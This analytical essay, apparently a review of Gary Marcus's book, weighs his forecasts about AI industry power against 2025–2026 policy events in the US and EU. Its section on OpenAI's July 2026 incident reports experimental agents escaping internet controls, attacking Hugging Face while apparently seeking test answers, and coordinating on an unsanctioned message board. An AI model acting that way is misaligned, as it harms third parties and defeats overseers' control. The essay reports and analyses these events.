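The events of June 2026 fit Marcus's account worst. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of American technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

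Marcus had written that government "dare not step on" a potential source of vast profits. In this case, officials took a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies simply get what they want from Washington.

It is much weaker evidence of public control. Congress did not vote on the arrangement, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). When officials decide case by case and in private, companies have good reason to seek their favour. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) describes an industry that uses the government when it can but sometimes has to appease it. Export controls are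 also meant to protect national security, so they do nothing for someone defamed by a chatbot or rejected by a hiring program. The state has gained power over the companies, but the public has gained little power over either. This looks more like a closer tie between the state and the companies than the independent oversight Marcus wanted.

Public opinion is clearly not on the industry's side. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults gave that answer and only 8% said too slowly. This doesn't count against the forecast of capture, because an industry can get its way despite public opposition. The New York Review of Books cites an Ipsos survey from late 2023 in which more than 70% of Americans already wanted standards to ensure AI is safe. Three years later, the federal framework is still nominally voluntary. The forecast has partly held, since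 voters have helped stop the companies from getting preemption but haven't obtained the protections they asked for.

### Europe, the book's exception

Marcus told Hendrix that the EU had a law while Americans were "sitting ducks". In January 2025 he predicted that much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance on AI rules.

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 despite heavy lobbying. Technology companies spent more than €100 million in one year trying to make its rules voluntary, and Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe. Social Europe reports that Google's chief executive met three European commissioners in a single day. The French start-up Mistral, with Cédric O's help, pressed for the law to exclude the large models that underlie chatbots, but the final Act covers them.

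Since 2 August 2026 it has also let the European Commission evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month.

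But a week before those powers began, the EU postponed another large part of the law through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Marcus lists bias in hiring among his twelve threats and thought people in Europe would soon be protected from it, but they will now wait at least 16 months longer.

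Birhane and colleagues fault the Commission for uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it had fully taken effect. The Dutch research group SOMO estimates in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025. But the Commission had another reason for delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The same amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which the industry would have had little reason to do if it had been in full control. Europe is still an exception, though a weaker one than the book suggested.

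### Has power become more concentrated?

Investment, computing capacity and market value have all moved in the direction Marcus feared:

- **Investment.** In 2024 Marcus estimated that about $50 billion had gone into making models bigger over the previous two years. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion in one year, mostly on data centres and equipment.
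- **Computing capacity.** Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. Their data cover only about 10 to 20% of the world's total.
- **Market value.** Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up about a fifth of the value of the S&P 500 share index when ChatGPT appeared, and about a third by the end of 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in late 2024 to $500 billion a year later.

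These figures measure economic size, which doesn't translate directly into power over the law. Microsoft and Meta were among the richest companies in the world when the Senate voted down their top priority.

They also seem to conflict with Marcus's own forecast of price wars, thin margins and no lasting technical advantage, or "moat", for any company. If anyone can copy the product and nobody makes much money from it, it is not obvious how a few executives could end up in control.

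Several firms may know how to build similar models and keep undercutting one another, even though hardly anyone else can afford the data centres. Airlines also combine fierce price competition with a small number of competitors. Low prices can even help the largest AI firms. Google and Microsoft can cover losses on AI with profits from advertising and office software, and can add AI to products that people already use, while a small rival has to survive on its thin margins. In Marcus's account, political power comes from the profits that officials expect, so a company can gain power before it makes a profit.

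Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious problem for his forecast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leaders. They bear out Marcus's prediction that American and Chinese models would converge, but they weaken the American companies' control over price and access, because a hospital or a government can run its own copy. These models still require chips and data centres, however, and Chinese success makes the argument about a race with China more persuasive in Washington.

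The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is also ambiguous evidence. New rivals could count against the forecast under the test set out earlier, and Anthropic is a real rival. It was discussing a valuation of $40 billion in late 2024 and reached $183 billion the following September. But it relies on Amazon and Google for money and computing power, much as OpenAI long relied on Microsoft. The group of leading companies has gained members but is not much easier to join. Its members disagree about regulation, and their spending in the New York primary largely cancelled out. The forecast has held for economic power and partly for power over public decisions.

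### Rosen's counterclaim

Rosen argues in The Washington Free Beacon that Marcus has the companies' motives backwards, and that the AI giants want regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors. A licence or safety audit costs a large company a tiny share of its revenue but could ruin a start-up.

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI models. The free-market site Econlib sees this as an attempt to have the government reduce competition. Small firms have also feared such rules. The European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied against strict EU rules on large models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Marcus quotes, calls the general argument that regulation keeps out competitors "sheer drivel". He says sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet thousands of them still open.

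The record since 2023 mostly goes against Rosen. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Microsoft and Meta then supported the moratorium on state laws. Fifty different state laws would be hardest on small firms with few lawyers, so a large company that wanted to shut out rivals might have welcomed them. Rosen could reply that the large companies want a single set of federal rules that they can shape, but Leading the Future wants those rules to be light, which would keep few competitors out.

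Anthropic fits Rosen's claim better than the others. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after amendments, endorsed California's later AI safety law and backed the campaign for stronger safeguards. But the heaviest duties in these state laws fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not on the small companies that Rosen says the rules are meant to exclude.

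## Voluntary promises and the eleven policies Marcus proposed

Until more state laws of this kind take effect, the public depends largely on AI companies' voluntary promises. Marcus expects these to fail because restraint is expensive and nobody can enforce it. A company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a company that breaks its promise faces little penalty. He told Hendrix that companies also don't know how to fix problems such as discrimination.

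### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then checked whether each company had published evidence before the end of 2024 that it had kept its promises.

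The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in that area.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. The companies did best on labelling AI-made images and audio, partly because those that make no such products passed automatically.

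The White House didn't set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that scored 50% kept half of its promises or all of them. That supports Marcus's point about enforcement. But the study measured behaviour only once, so it can't show whether companies abandon promises when keeping them becomes costly.

### Three editions of the transparency index

The book cites the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of secrecy. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored ten companies on 100 criteria. Meta had the best score, 54%, and Marcus (2024) notes that every company received a failing grade. His figures were out of date by the time the book appeared. The index's second edition, published in May 2024, reported that the average had risen from 37% to 58% and the best score to 85%.

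The gain didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, found an average score of 40 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the later fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on public information, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 they made several criteria stricter and added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

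Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and that Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which can insist on answers before they sign a contract. Someone using a free chatbot can't do that. Market pressure may therefore work better than Marcus suggests, but only for customers with bargaining power.

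### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's escaped agents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, provided a more direct test. It set out the safety measures required at each level of model capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put those measures in place before a model reached the next level.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. It argued that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

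This is almost exactly the mechanism Marcus describes, and Anthropic gave it as the reason. The decision is defensible, since a pause that handed the lead to less careful companies might have made nobody safer, but the same reasoning supports rules that bind every company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

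Anthropic didn't abandon its policy altogether. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and outside reviews, but it was the fifth version since February. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but a company that can rewrite its rules every month or so is not bound by them as it would be by a law.

OpenAI's precautions failed in July 2026, when the company was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets and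 were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November for allegedly misleading the public about safety and failing to monitor its experiments. The state's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims.

The attack doesn't show that OpenAI weakened a safety rule to save money, which is what the forecast predicts. But if California's figures are correct, they reveal another weakness of self-regulation, because the company decides which of its failures to disclose.

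Voluntary measures have still had some effect. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments published information about what their models could do, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test theirs. GovAI adds that company safety policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The forecast has held, though the clearest evidence comes from a single company. Anthropic had campaigned for stronger safeguards and kept its promise for more than two years, so it was a harder test of Marcus's argument than most rivals would have been.

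### The eleven demands

Marcus wants binding laws instead. He told Hendrix that he had kept his list as short as he could and wished it had only one item. Most of the demands are meant to limit harm, but the tax incentives and public research are meant to produce a different and more controllable kind of AI.

| Demand | What the book asks | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Developers get consent from writers and artists, and pay them | Two judges had sided with AI companies on training; Anthropic had agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books | A court has approved the settlement; other major cases continue |
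| Privacy | Limits on how companies collect and use personal data | No general federal law | No general federal law |
| Transparency | Disclosure of five kinds, from training data to known risks | California and New York had passed laws covering part of this | California's law is in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Liability | Companies pay for the harm they cause | No federal law specific to AI | Still none, but California is suing OpenAI under general laws |
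| AI literacy | The public learns what AI can and can't do | Government encouragement, but no national requirement | No national requirement |
| Independent oversight | Outside experts check companies' systems | Mostly at the companies' discretion | Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| Layered oversight | Several bodies check AI, before and after release | A patchwork of existing agencies and state laws | More state laws, and voluntary federal testing |
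| Tax and other incentives | Rewards for AI that benefits society | No federal scheme of this kind | No federal scheme of this kind |
| A dedicated agency | A permanent expert regulator | None | A bill proposes a federal department |
| International governance | Countries coordinate their rules | Talks and declarations, but no global regulator | No global regulator |
| Research into trustworthy AI | Public money for alternatives to today's models | Industry spending dwarfs public funding | Industry spending has grown further |

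Congress has not enacted any of the eleven policies in the form Marcus wanted. States have made most of the progress, and they have gone furthest on disclosure, which burdens companies less than most of his other demands.

### Five kinds of transparency

Marcus divides transparency into five kinds:

- **Data:** a list of what a model learned from, detailed enough to reveal copyrighted works and likely sources of bias.
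- **Algorithmic:** an explanation when, for example, a system rejects someone's loan application.
- **Source:** labels that tell people when content is AI-generated.
- **Environmental and labour:** figures for energy, water and carbon emissions, and information about the working conditions of people who label data.
- **Corporate:** what a company knows about the risks of its own products, along with a public database of incidents.

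California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Both laws mainly cover corporate transparency, and only partly, because companies report incidents to state officials, while Marcus wanted a public database. Neither law requires a list of training data, explanations of individual decisions or labels on AI content. They don't close the gap in environmental disclosure either. Stanford HAI found that ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed none of the key information on energy, carbon or water.

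The penalties are also light. A first violation of the New York law can cost up to $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes.

Algorithmic transparency is the hardest of the five to achieve by law, because nobody knows exactly why a large language model produces a particular answer. Marcus accepts this and thinks society should wait for better technology. In practice, his demand would keep today's models out of decisions such as lending, which goes much further than requiring disclosure.

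### Data rights and liability

Courts have done more than Congress to determine what developers owe the people whose work they use. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission. One warned that such copying would often be illegal. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026.

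That is a large sum, but it doesn't give authors the right Marcus asked for. The claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so a developer that buys a copy of each book may still be able to train on it without the author's consent. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* says that the Trump administration considers training on copyrighted work legal but wants Congress to leave such disputes to the courts.

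At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested lawsuits as another alternative to regulation, asking Marcus why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley was amazed that anyone could think the courts were slower than Congress. Marcus (2026) returns to this exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* to answer investors who now present liability as a reason not to regulate, pointing out that aviation has both liability and regulation.

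The evidence so far favors Hawley on speed. The authors who sued Anthropic won their settlement within about two years, while Congress has passed no general AI safety law in the three years since the hearing. But copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, some filed in 2023, were still pending in November 2026, and even a quick settlement comes after the harm has been done.

California's case will test how far older laws reach. It relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court order, $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, and any profits from the alleged violations. A win would weaken Marcus's claim that existing law leaves large gaps. But federal legislation could make such cases harder. MacKenzie says in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State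 AI Laws* that the administration's proposal would shield AI companies from liability under state and federal law.

### Independent oversight

Outsiders can discover things a company has missed or kept quiet. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). But such investigations require access, which a company can refuse. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of only 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and noted that researchers may fear legal action if they probe a system without permission.

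Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to be audited every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This is closer to what Marcus wants than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. How well the audits work will depend largely on the standards auditors apply and on who pays them, because an auditor that needs a client's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Yearly audits are also infrequent for an industry that releases new models every few months.

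### An agency like the one for drugs

Marcus calls a dedicated agency "the single best thing that Congress could do". He compares it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines are safe and effective enough to sell. He told Hendrix that nobody expects senators to study the trial data when a weight-loss drug such as Wegovy arrives. AI also changes too fast for Congress to write a law about each new model.

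The comparison works well for expertise but less well for testing. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use, but a chatbot has many uses and its maker can change it at any time.

The FDA also regulates human trials before a drug goes on sale, and this part of the comparison has become more relevant since the book came out. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models behind the summer's cyberattacks had not been released, and they want the law to cover development and testing as well. Marcus's book drew on an idea for a digital regulator from Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown scholar.

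Marcus doubted that Congress would create an AI agency any time soon, since it would take a lot of work and intrude on existing agencies' territory. He was right. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. That goes well beyond the book's proposal for an agency modelled on the FDA, which would approve products it judged safe.

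The White House has preferred looser arrangements. In *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus (2026) called June's executive order on testing a step in the right direction but complained that companies could choose to ignore it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, led by the director of national intelligence. This is a presidential task force, whereas Marcus wants a permanent regulator.

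### Could the industry set its own standards?

Rosen would rather rely on industry associations, which he thinks can set independent, enforceable guidelines that work better than government rules. The closest existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its six members scored an average of 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

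That is the best evidence for Rosen's view, but the members include the richest AI developers and were all among the first to sign, so they might have done as well without the Forum. The transparency index covers five of the members, but they finished only in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little incentive to earn a very good one.

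The Forum mostly offers technical guidance, whereas Rosen's proposal depends on enforcement. American stockbrokers answer to an industry body that can fine or expel them, but federal law requires most of them to join, and a government agency supervises the body. Companies would also find it hard to agree on strict standards. Shapero reports that Anthropic changed its policy partly because the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

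In October 2026, after reports of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic as well, Marcus restated his case more strongly. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that companies should withdraw such agents until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". He compares the administration's requests for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports of their crimes.

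Anthropic and OpenAI both helped found the Forum, so their failures make it harder to trust an association run by such companies. But a recall would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved were not yet on the market.

### The boycott and the indifferent public

In the book's epilogue, Marcus also proposes that consumers boycott generative AI companies that don't pay artists and writers for their work. He told Hendrix that six months without users would have an "amazing consequence", though he didn't expect to persuade enough people.

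ChatGPT kept growing despite Marcus's call for a boycott. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), 1.2 billion a year later. A boycott has the same weakness as Anthropic's pause. Anyone who gives up a useful tool loses all its benefits, and achieves almost nothing unless millions of others do the same.

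Jewell could have predicted this. He argues that people who download pirated software and trade their privacy for convenience won't fight for copyright or data protection, and he asks how often the dangers of AI came up in the 2024 presidential campaign. The growth of ChatGPT fits his view, but people can use a product and still be unhappy with how it is governed, and the polls and the midterms showed plenty of discontent. Jewell was right about how consumers behave but underestimated how much voters would come to care. His narrower point about copyright may still be right, since neither the polls nor the elections tested it.

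The copyright evidence gives some support to Jewell's other claim, that new rules would serve the powerful. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement that would have ruined a small competitor, and the owners of large catalogues stand to gain most from any system of payment. The White House proposal also fits his argument, if its critics are right about the shield from liability. The state safety laws don't fit it, because they burden the largest developers most.

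Hawley raised a similar worry in 2023, when he told Marcus that agencies "usually get captured" by the interests they regulate. Marcus's layered oversight would make capture harder, because a company would have to win over several bodies instead of one.
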